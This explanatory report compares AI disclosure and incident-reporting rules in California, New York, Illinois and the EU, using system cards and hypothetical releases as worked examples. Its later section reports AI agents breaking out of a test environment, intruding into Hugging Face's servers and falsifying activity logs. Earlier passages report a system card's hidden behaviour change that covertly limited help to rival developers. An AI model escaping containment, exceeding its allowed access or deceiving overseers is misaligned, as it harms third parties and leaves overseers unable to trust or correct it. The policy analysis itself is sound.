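# Designing overlapping AI disclosure regimes so that they stay consistent and inform their readers

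## What frontier AI developers disclose and when a disclosure informs

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. They publish, or send to governments, a growing set of documents about what their models can do, how the companies tested them, which risks they take seriously and how they address those risks. Most of these disclosures began as voluntary practice, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since written much of that practice into law. Because these laws differ, a company may now describe the same test in several documents, for different readers and under different rules.

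### Four layers of disclosure

Frontier AI developers disclose information in four kinds of documents: system cards, safety frameworks, documents required by law, and voluntary pledges. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a convenient example because it has contributed to all four.

A system card is a developer's report on a single model at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long and covers topics from biological weapons to coding scores. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted users.

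A safety framework is a developer's standing policy for judging and limiting severe risks from all its models. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July. Under it, Anthropic tests its models against thresholds for catastrophic risk and periodically publishes a risk report that covers them all.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is an example of a legally required disclosure. The company wrote it to satisfy California's SB 53 and also uses it for the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic published it on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described it as the first such plan from a major AI company. Anthropic deliberately keeps it separate from its other safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Readers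 cannot assume that one restates the other, because the compliance framework covers what regulators demand, while the Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company considers best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the legal requirements.

The pledge is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that the signatories promised to publish how they assess risks, to name the risks they consider intolerable, and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not contain those risks. Such a pledge is a promise to produce the other documents and act on them, and it contains almost no information about any particular model.

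AI developers began making different kinds of disclosure at different times. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card, a page or two describing a machine-learning model's intended uses and how its accuracy varied between groups of people. Developers kept the idea but greatly expanded it. By 2023 attention had moved to severe risks. That summer several leading companies promised the White House that they would report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, and in September Anthropic issued the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI Seoul Summit spread the practice of publishing such frameworks. Companies without one were to publish one before the next summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*.

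In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader California bill, and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), found that the industry had not settled on norms for transparency. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information and outsiders have the means to check it. SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, was meant to implement those recommendations. The EU's Code of Practice also dates from 2025, the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and none of these measures replaces an earlier one.

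### One test result in four places

The September system card includes a test of cyberattack ability that Anthropic developed with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The model receives 50 groups of known crashes in an old version, Firefox 147, and tries to turn each into an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants. It gets five attempts at each group, or 250 in total. An attempt earns full marks if the exploit reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 245 times (98%), compared with 221 for its predecessor, Mythos 5, and 131 for another Anthropic model, Opus 5. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox, which would normally confine such an attack, and Mozilla has since patched the flaws.

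The compliance framework classifies models by tier. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack techniques but still needs people to carry out a large operation, while a Tier 2 model runs whole operations by itself and invents new methods. Anthropic weighed the Firefox result along with several others and placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, adding that the model was getting closer to Tier 2.

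Evidence from cyber testing reaches the Responsible Scaling Policy less directly. The part of the card that applies that policy covers chemical and biological weapons and autonomy, while a separate part judges cyberattack ability against the compliance framework's tiers. Cyber testing still informs the policy through the risk reports. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the danger from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Under the Seoul pledge, all this evidence is reduced to a yes-or-no answer on whether the risk has reached a level the company called intolerable and whether the safeguards keep it below that level.

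Each of these versions can be accurate and still mislead someone who reads only that one. Someone who sees "98%" without learning that the sandbox was missing will overrate the model, and someone who sees only "the lower of two tiers" may well underrate it.

### Readers and their decisions

How much any of this matters depends on who is reading and what they have to decide.

| Reader | What they must decide | What would help them |
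|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Whether to question, investigate or fine a developer; whether the rules need changing | Results set against the thresholds the developer promised to respect |
| Auditors and outside evaluators | Whether the developer's claims hold up | Methods and results in enough detail to repeat or dispute |
| Business customers | Whether to buy, for which tasks, and with what controls of their own | The behaviour of the version on sale, safeguards included |
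| Researchers | Which risks to study and whether an apparent trend is real | Measurements that stay the same across models and years |
| Journalists | Whether something has changed and deserves a story | A clear account of what is new since the last document |
| The public | Whether to use the products; which policies and politicians to support | A short judgement from someone they have reason to trust |

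The Firefox figure is much more useful to a regulator worried about the underlying model than to a business that buys Fable 5.1, because it describes Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off. When Fable's safeguards flag a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, usually answers instead, and Anthropic considers Fable's performance on cyber tasks nearly identical to Opus 4.8's.

### The chain from duty to action

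In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) study eighteen disclosure policies, from food labels to reports on factory pollution, and describe a successful policy as a cycle. An organisation discloses information, users take it in and change what they do, and the organisation notices and changes its own conduct. They say a policy has effects if people behave differently because of it, but is effective only if the difference advances the policy's aim. By this definition, a law that makes system cards longer has an effect even if the longer cards do not advance the law's aim.

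For AI it helps to cut the cycle into smaller steps, because a disclosure can fail at any of them:

1. Someone asks for the fact, through a law, a contract or public pressure.
2. The developer states it, in words definite enough to be wrong.
3. The reader finds it.
4. The reader understands it well enough to connect it with a decision.
5. The reader believes it.
6. The reader acts on it.
7. The developer notices and responds.

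Fung and colleagues argue that whether users take in information depends on its value to them, its fit with the way they already make decisions, and whether they can understand it. Some of the disclosure schemes they examine failed. US employers must post data sheets on hazardous chemicals at work, but one study found that workers understood only about 60% of the contents. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 were easy to read but failed because they gave people nothing definite to do.

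The book's main example of success is the hygiene grade, A, B or C, that Los Angeles restaurants must display in their windows. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) cites early research in which restaurants with high grades gained revenue, those with a C lost it, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell. Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2019 and found that a salmonella outbreak across Southern California before the grades were introduced could explain the fall in admissions.

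A letter grade is a poor model for AI risk. Fung and colleagues warn that such shortcuts confuse people when the underlying knowledge is changing fast or experts dispute it, and both are true of AI risk. Company financial reporting is the closer parallel. Of the eight policies they examined in detail, it was the only one besides letter grades that had become part of both users' and disclosers' routine decisions. Few investors can interpret accounts unaided, so brokers and analysts do it for them, and executives watch the resulting share price. System cards have begun to attract interpreters too. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, works through the September card for a wider readership. But AI developers get no daily signal about safety comparable to the share price, which reaches executives whether or not anyone complains.

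The fifth step, belief, needs more attention than the book gives it, because the book's account of how users respond assumes that the information is accurate. Outsiders can rarely rerun a developer's tests. Anthropic's staff had estimated that an earlier model gave them a roughly fourfold productivity gain, and in the September card the company printed an outside evaluator's suspicion that this was too high. Publishing that doubt gives readers some reason to trust Anthropic's other numbers. But it does not replace an audit, and the evaluator noted that checking Anthropic's method was outside the scope of the work.

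Sometimes a disclosure does lead readers to object and the developer to respond quickly. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 disclosed that, in a narrow set of cases, the system would alter its handling of requests without users knowing, so as not to help them develop rival frontier models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, another LessWrong review, reports that readers found the passage and objected loudly, and that Anthropic made the intervention visible within 48 hours. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models has an entry on the safeguard dated 11 June, two days after release. This case was close to ideal, though, because the fact was easy to grasp and directly affected paying customers. Neither is true of an estimate of how likely a model is to help cause a catastrophe.

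### The case against mandated disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, think such successes are too rare to build policy on. Mandated disclosure may be the regulatory tool that American lawmakers use most often and least successfully, according to Ben-Shahar (2014) in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of their book of that name. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue that this is partly because lawmakers, disclosers and readers must all succeed at a long series of unlikely tasks, which they seldom do. Legislators still pass such mandates, often unanimously, because more information sounds harmless. For example, California's Senate voted 37 to 0 for SB 53, according to the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

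They also say disclosure can overwhelm people in two ways, through overload (too much information in one document) or accumulation (too many documents). *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) gives the example of a US consumer agency that designed a much-improved mortgage form, which did well in laboratory tests. At closing, however, borrowers received it as one of at least 50 forms, in a stack that could easily exceed a hundred pages. No single agency had the authority to reduce the stack. Each lawmaker draws on the same public attention without considering how much is left for other lawmakers' disclosures.

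The book's argument may apply less to some readers of AI disclosures. *TMI?* (Bubb 2015), a review of the book, points out that its typical case is an inexperienced person making an unfamiliar choice opposite a specialist. A state attorney general or a professional evaluator, by contrast, can spend a week on a system card if the job requires it. Bubb would test which disclosures work rather than presume against all of them, which seems the better course for a field this young. A separate response, in The Regulatory Review, is that the book overlooks many cases where disclosure does appear to work.

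Part of the disagreement is about intermediaries. Ben-Shahar and Schneider hold that good intermediaries mostly replace mandates and do not need them. Fung and colleagues point to US mortgage data, which banks disclosed only because the law compelled them, and which community groups then used to expose racial discrimination in lending. AI looks more like the mortgage case, since an analyst cannot buy or observe the results of a developer's internal tests. The first interpreters of system cards did work from voluntary documents, so the argument for a mandate is that it prevents a company from quietly ending publication once the results become awkward.

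The accumulation of disclosures is the harder objection to answer, because experts face it too. California, New York, Illinois and the EU each set their own requirements, but nobody controls the total amount of disclosure. Even the LessWrong reviewer, who reads these cards for others, now covers mainly what has changed, because new ones are published so often.

### Two senses of consistency

When several documents describe the same work, people ask that they be consistent, and they can mean two different things by it.

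One test is that the documents do not contradict each other. The June 2026 card failed it because its executive summary rated alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as "low", while the detailed section rated it "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June, sixteen days after release. The error was one word, but two months later the company did raise its rating to "low". Its September summary described this as a move up from "very low". A reader who had kept only the uncorrected June summary could not have reconciled that with the "low" printed there.

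In the other sense, a disclosure informs if a reader can compare it with another company's and learn which model is riskier or which safeguards are stronger. Fung and colleagues' definition of a transparency system requires information "structured for comparability" and regular updates, and they argue that only a government can impose common measures, formats and timing. Without these, a reader of Anthropic's Firefox test results can compare Mythos 5.1's score with those of Anthropic's earlier models but not with a rival model's.

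A company can meet either standard and fail the other. If it pastes the same vague paragraph into every filing, it avoids contradicting itself but tells readers nothing. Two companies could also fill in identical templates and each contradict what it had published elsewhere. Even a single company's results can stop being comparable when a test changes. For the September card, Anthropic updated a test of practical virology knowledge. Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55 on the new version, whereas Mythos 5 had scored 0.56 and Opus 5 had scored 0.59 on the old one. Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter, and it published both sets of scores. If it had published only the new ones, readers relying on the older cards would have seen the ranking reverse without being able to tell why.

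## What the laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require

California, New York and Illinois have passed nearly identical laws. Each requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, and a transparency report for every new model, and each defines catastrophe by deaths and financial damage. The European Union covers more models and more kinds of risk, but most of the information it requires goes to a regulator and stays confidential. A developer that sells in all four jurisdictions can write one public document for the three states, but it must give the EU regulator a separate, fuller one.

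The state rules are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. In the EU, the AI Act sets binding duties in general terms, and the voluntary Code of Practice spells out how a company can meet them. A company that does not sign the Code must show compliance with the Act another way. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says that EU regulators will presume that signatories who follow the Code comply. But the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

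| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who the rules cover | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations; no revenue test |
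| Risks | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind | Same | Same | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and others the provider identifies |
| Documents | Safety framework, transparency report, summaries of internal-use risk | Same, plus a disclosure statement | Same as New York, plus an audit report from 2028 | Safety framework, model report, model documentation, and public summaries where needed |
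| Recipients | The public; Office of Emergency Services for internal-use summaries | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | The public; the state emergency management agency | AI Office; businesses that build on the model; sometimes the public |
| Timing | Report by release; changed framework within 30 days; internal-use summaries every three months or on another schedule | Same; disclosure statement every two years | Same, but framework duty starts in 2028; disclosure statement every year | Framework settled two weeks before release; model report by release |
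| Redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other legal duties | Same | Same | None in the framework sent to the AI Office; public summaries may omit sensitive details |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

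### What changed in 2026

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed S. 8828, which repealed that act's text and substituted one modelled on California's law. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) lists the bill as chapter 96 of the laws of 2026. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), the change narrowed the group of developers covered, reduced the penalties and delayed enforcement to 1 January 2027.

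New York made at least one drafting error when it copied from California's law. California exempts reports on internal-use risk from its public records law by citing the section that requires those reports. New York copied the exemption but put the reporting duty in a different section, so its exemption cites a section that requires no such report. A court would probably read the clause as the legislature meant it, but a company deciding how frankly to write a confidential summary would want the error corrected.

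According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, most of which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duties to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor take effect a year later. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three state laws as sharing one core template.

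In the European Union, the duties stayed the same, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them. Providers of general-purpose models have had to comply since 2 August 2025. *Overview of the Code of Practice*, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. That month, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the Commission could now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine their providers.

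The state definitions match today but may diverge. California's Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the state's definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. New York's office must make its first recommendations for updating that state's law in a report due from January 2028, and the Illinois agency must do so by January 2029. If California raises its computing threshold first, a model could fall outside California's law but remain covered by the other two.

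### Who the rules cover

The state laws have two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that passes that mark in the summer therefore takes on the heavier duties on the following 1 January.

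These laws require frontier developers below the revenue threshold to publish only a basic transparency report. It gives the company's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, supported languages and kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, none of which concerns catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents to the state and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also forbid them from silencing or punishing safety staff who report dangers. The penalty clauses in all three laws cover only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that published nothing would break the law without incurring these fines.

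The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and applies regardless of revenue. The EU presumes that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, though the provider can try to rebut this. A company with modest sales that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations would normally have to produce a full set of safety documents for the EU but would have no obligations under these three state laws.

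The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it. They also warned that the 10^25 threshold covered a handful of models when the EU passed the Act but might soon cover many more. The Code allows small companies to comply in simpler ways, but a fixed computing threshold becomes easier to cross every year, and the states' higher threshold will face the same problem later.

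### Which risks count

The three states define catastrophic risk in the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
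- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share value does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

The EU's term, systemic risk, has no minimum number of deaths or dollars in damage. Under the Code, a signatory must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions. It must then look for other risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, and decide which ones its model poses. A model that helped to swing an election could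 fall under the EU's rules but would fall outside the states' definition, because it would have caused no deaths or loss of property.

Both lists include cyberattacks but define them differently. The states count an attack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, while the EU's category includes help for human attackers. The difference matters for a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic placed in its lower cyber tier because it still needs people to run a large operation. On a literal reading, a disaster that attackers caused with such a model's help would count under the EU's rules but not California's. Anthropic reports on such help anyway, but a less forthcoming developer could leave it out of a state report and argue that the law never required it.

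### Public summaries and confidential reports

The state laws require a safety framework to cover ten topics, including the thresholds a developer uses to identify dangerous abilities, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside evaluators, its protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and its handling of risks from models used inside the company. The transparency report applies the framework to one model. In it, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps it took under the framework. All three laws accept a system card in place of a separate report. None sets a minimum level of detail, so a summary could be anything from a few paragraphs to 200 pages.

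The EU framework covers many of the same topics, but the company must also justify the level of risk it accepts. For each risk it divides into tiers, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must state its assumptions. State law does not require this forecast. Under the European Commission's text, the company must give the AI Office access to the unredacted version within five business days of confirming a framework or an update.

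The model report is even more detailed. The company must argue in it that the model's risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official who doubts a score can therefore read some of the answers behind it, while a reader of a state transparency report may have only the company's account of the score.

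The Code requires public summaries of the framework and the model report only where the public needs them to assess or reduce systemic risk. European readers may learn more from disclosures required by American law than from those required by their own, since they can also read the system cards that developers publish to comply with California law.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) provides a standard Model Documentation Form, on which a provider records technical facts about its model. Some entries are for companies that build products on the model, and others are for regulators that ask for them. The form is closer to a shared template than anything in the state laws, but most of it describes the model and how the company built it, and it contains little about severe risk.

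The states pay more attention than the European Union to models that a company has not released. These models may be more capable than any on sale, and the company's staff may already rely on them. California, New York and Illinois all require a large developer to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A developer in California can choose the other schedule and notify the Office of Emergency Services, but New York's office must agree to it. The Illinois clause also mentions agreement, but it is unclear whether the agency must approve the schedule or only later updates. The summaries are confidential. Because the duty covers "any assessment", a company that carried out none in a quarter would apparently have nothing to send, although its framework must explain how it assesses such risks.

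### Redactions and penalties

The states let a developer remove material from its published documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. In the EU, the company gives officials the full framework, and its secrets are protected mainly by confidentiality rules in the AI Act that restrict what officials can do with it.

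A large developer risks a state penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, report a serious incident or follow its own framework, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Honest and reasonable mistakes in its statements are exempt. Only a state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. New York and Illinois can also charge $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement.

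If one false sentence in a system card broke all three state laws, and each state treated it as a first violation, the fines would total at most $3 million, a small sum for the companies involved. In the EU, the maximum for a company with €20 billion in turnover would be €600 million, or 3%. Even for a company with €500 million in turnover, close to the states' revenue threshold, 3% is €15 million, the same as the EU's fixed figure. However, the EU fine is for breaching the AI Act, and departing from the voluntary Code would not by itself prove a breach.

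### A release in February 2027

A hypothetical private company with several billion dollars in revenue has signed the whole Code and already has a safety framework on its website. It has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and plans to release it in the United States and Europe on Wednesday 17 February 2027. It has revised its framework for the release and confirms the new version on 3 February, the last day the Code allows. No serious incident has occurred, so no incident deadlines apply.

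| Document | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the model meets the EU threshold | European Commission | Within two weeks of the company learning that the model meets it or will do so; probably months before release |
| New York disclosure statement | Office in the Department of Financial Services | On file from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois disclosure statement | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | On file from 1 January 2027 |
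| Revised framework, unredacted | EU AI Office | 10 February |
| Revised framework, public version with reasons for any material change | The public, under California and New York law | 5 March |
| Transparency report, or a system card containing it | The public, under all three state laws | 17 February |
| Model report | EU AI Office | 17 February |
| Model documentation | Businesses that build on the model; regulators on request | 17 February |
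| Summaries of the framework and model report | The public, under the Code | Only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | One agency in each of the three states | Every three months or on another schedule, whatever the release date |

Under the Code, if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim model report at once and the full report up to 15 business days late, in this case by 10 March. The company must also publish two descriptions of its training data, one under the AI Act and one under an older California law.

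The states allow 30 days to publish a materially changed framework, so the company could release its model and a system card applying the new framework on 17 February but not publish the framework until 5 March. For those 16 days, outside readers could not check the system card's results against the rules the company had used, although the AI Office would have had those rules a week before release. A careful company would publish everything together, which the laws allow.

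On its plain wording, the Illinois law requires a transparency report from 2027 that summarises assessments carried out under the company's framework, but it does not require a framework until 2028. This company can comply because California and New York require it to have one.

### Sorting the content

A company can draft much of the content once and reuse it. The three states list the same items for the transparency report, almost word for word, so a single system card can cover them all if its risk summaries are also in the machine-readable format that Illinois requires. The EU's documentation form also asks for the release date, kinds of output and intended uses, with the same meaning. The EU requires the same information as several parts of the framework, too: who inside the company is responsible for managing risk, how the company updates the document, and why it made the latest changes.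 The states and the EU both require information about outside evaluators, although the AI Office receives more detail.

Other requirements look the same but call for different answers, and the largest of these concerns risk. An honest company could tell California that its model poses no catastrophic risk from cyberattacks, because the model cannot carry one out alone. The same company could tell the AI Office that the model poses a systemic risk from cyberattacks, because it makes human attackers much more effective. Anyone who saw both statements without the definitions would suspect that one was false.

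The laws also differ on when a model counts as released. The states count a model as deployed once a third party can use it, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Illinois's exception also covers access mainly for researching the model. If the company let university scientists study the model in January, Illinois would clearly not treat that as deployment. California and New York might, if the research was neither development nor evaluation, and the transparency report would then be due a month earlier. The EU's deadlines depend on when the model reaches the European market. If the company had launched in the United States in February and in Europe in April, its EU model report would not have been due until April.

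California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic in its framework, while the New York State Senate's text requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Differences in wording like this may turn out to mean nothing, but New York could fairly expect more from the same framework, so a company that wants one framework for all three states should write to New York's standard.

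The other requirements appear in only some of the laws. Only the EU requires the assessment of harmful manipulation, the forecast of when future models will reach higher risk tiers, the sample outputs and the documentation for businesses. Only the states require regular summaries of internal-use risk as separate documents. New York and Illinois require disclosure statements, which list the company's names, addresses and contacts and, for a private company, everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the past five years. These statements contain nothing about the model's safety. In February 2027, New York requires every safety document required by California, which wrote the template.

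## One incident, several reporting deadlines

The hypothetical company that releases its model in February 2027 can plan months ahead for deadlines that don't depend on an incident. If an incident occurs, the company has days to work out whether the law requires a report, who receives it and when it is due. California, New York and Illinois agree on which incidents count but allow different amounts of time to report them. The EU's Code of Practice covers a different set of incidents and sets four deadlines of its own.

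### What counts, and when the clock starts

The states require reports of a "critical safety incident". California's definition, as the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces it, covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk, as the state defines it, comes about and does harm;
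- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

New York and Illinois copied this definition. The EU's Code sorts incidents by the harm they do, and the harm sets the deadline.

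| | The clock starts when the developer | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | discovers the incident | 15 days | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from 2027 | determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, from 2027 | knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
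| EU Code | becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | AI Office |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states give the developer 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. That rule applies only to events that already meet the definition of an incident.

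Suppose a developer loses control of a model and one person dies, with nobody else in danger. The developer must report to New York and Illinois within 72 hours, to the AI Office within 10 days and to California within 15 days.

The deadlines also start at different points, which can matter more than their length. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), California's law requires a report only once an incident has definitely happened, while in New York a company must report once it reasonably believes one has. SB 53 does not define "discovering", so a company could investigate for weeks and argue that its 15 days had not begun. Even an official California State Assembly analysis of the bill described the period as 15 days from the incident itself. Under that reading, a company that took 16 days to notice an incident would already have missed the deadline.

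New York's wording has a smaller problem. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours run from a determination "or" from a reasonable belief. Belief normally comes first, so a company that wanted more time could claim to rely on the determination. Illinois avoids this ambiguity by mentioning only the belief.

### A theft with no injuries

On Monday 1 March 2027, the same company finds that an outsider has copied the weights of its new model. Nobody has been hurt. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the company's monitoring and try to remove its safeguards, so a government worried about catastrophic risk would presumably want to know.

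None of the three states requires a report. The theft is unauthorised access to weights, but it has not resulted in death or injury. The company has not lost control of the model in a way that hurt anyone, and the deception came from the thief, not the model.

The only remaining possibility is harm from a catastrophic risk. The states' $1 billion threshold for property losses covers intangible property, so a lawyer might argue that the theft of the weights is a loss on that scale. But the loss must arise from an incident in which the model does something on the states' list, such as carrying out a cyberattack or evading its developer's control, so a human thief copying a file does not qualify. The argument would be much stronger if the model had copied itself out, though the company would still have its own copy and might struggle to show what it had lost.

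Under the EU's Code, theft of weights is a serious cybersecurity breach, and the company must send the AI Office a first report by 6 March. The company must then send further reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final one within 60 days after that. These reports cover the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures. The company may be sending updates for a long time, because it is hard to say when the theft of a file that anyone can copy again is resolved.

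| Authority | Must the company report the theft? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, by 6 March |
| California Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York Department of Financial Services | No |
| Illinois emergency management agency and attorney general | No |

The company could still tell the states voluntarily, and it would probably call the FBI. The AI Office has no duty under the Code to pass the report on to California or New York.

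Suppose the thieves use the model in an attack on a hospital, and a patient is injured. At noon on Saturday 20 March, the company learns enough to reasonably believe that its stolen model was responsible. Because the theft has resulted in bodily injury, the company must report it to New York and Illinois by noon on Tuesday 23 March. California's deadline is 4 April if the company "discovered" the incident on the 20th, or 10 April if discovery requires confirmation, which the company obtains on the 26th. The company's home state could therefore learn of the theft about a month after Brussels.

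California's lawmakers did consider thefts that injure nobody. The whistleblower part of SB 53, reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, defines a critical safety incident more broadly, so stealing weights also counts if it causes damage to or loss of property. That definition helps determine which employees get special protection as risk staff, but it does not require the company to report anything. The vetoed SB 1047 went further. In AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the theft of weights is an incident if it "demonstrably increases" the risk of critical harm, even if nobody is injured.

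### The intrusions of 2026

The first public test of these definitions involved intrusions by AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two models it was testing internally had got out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar cases within days. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, adds that Reuters later connected OpenAI to an earlier intrusion the company had not disclosed, into a German website in May.

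California's reporting duty produced none of these disclosures. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local reported that the later cases also fell outside the law. The office told the site that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

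Most of the definition does not fit the Hugging Face case, since no one has reported deaths, injuries or damage on the scale of $1 billion. The part about deception might fit. An outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had falsified some records of their activity. They did so during an evaluation, but SB 53 exempts only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed this one to measure cybersecurity skill. A regulator who wanted a report could have argued that the exemption did not apply and that the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Whether the risk was materially higher is a matter of judgement, and California's officials evidently decided it was not.

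The public learned a good deal from the voluntary disclosures, but OpenAI controlled their scope. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their review in late August. OpenAI limited the review to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. If a reporting duty had applied, a regulator would have asked whether OpenAI already knew enough in May to start the reporting deadline running.

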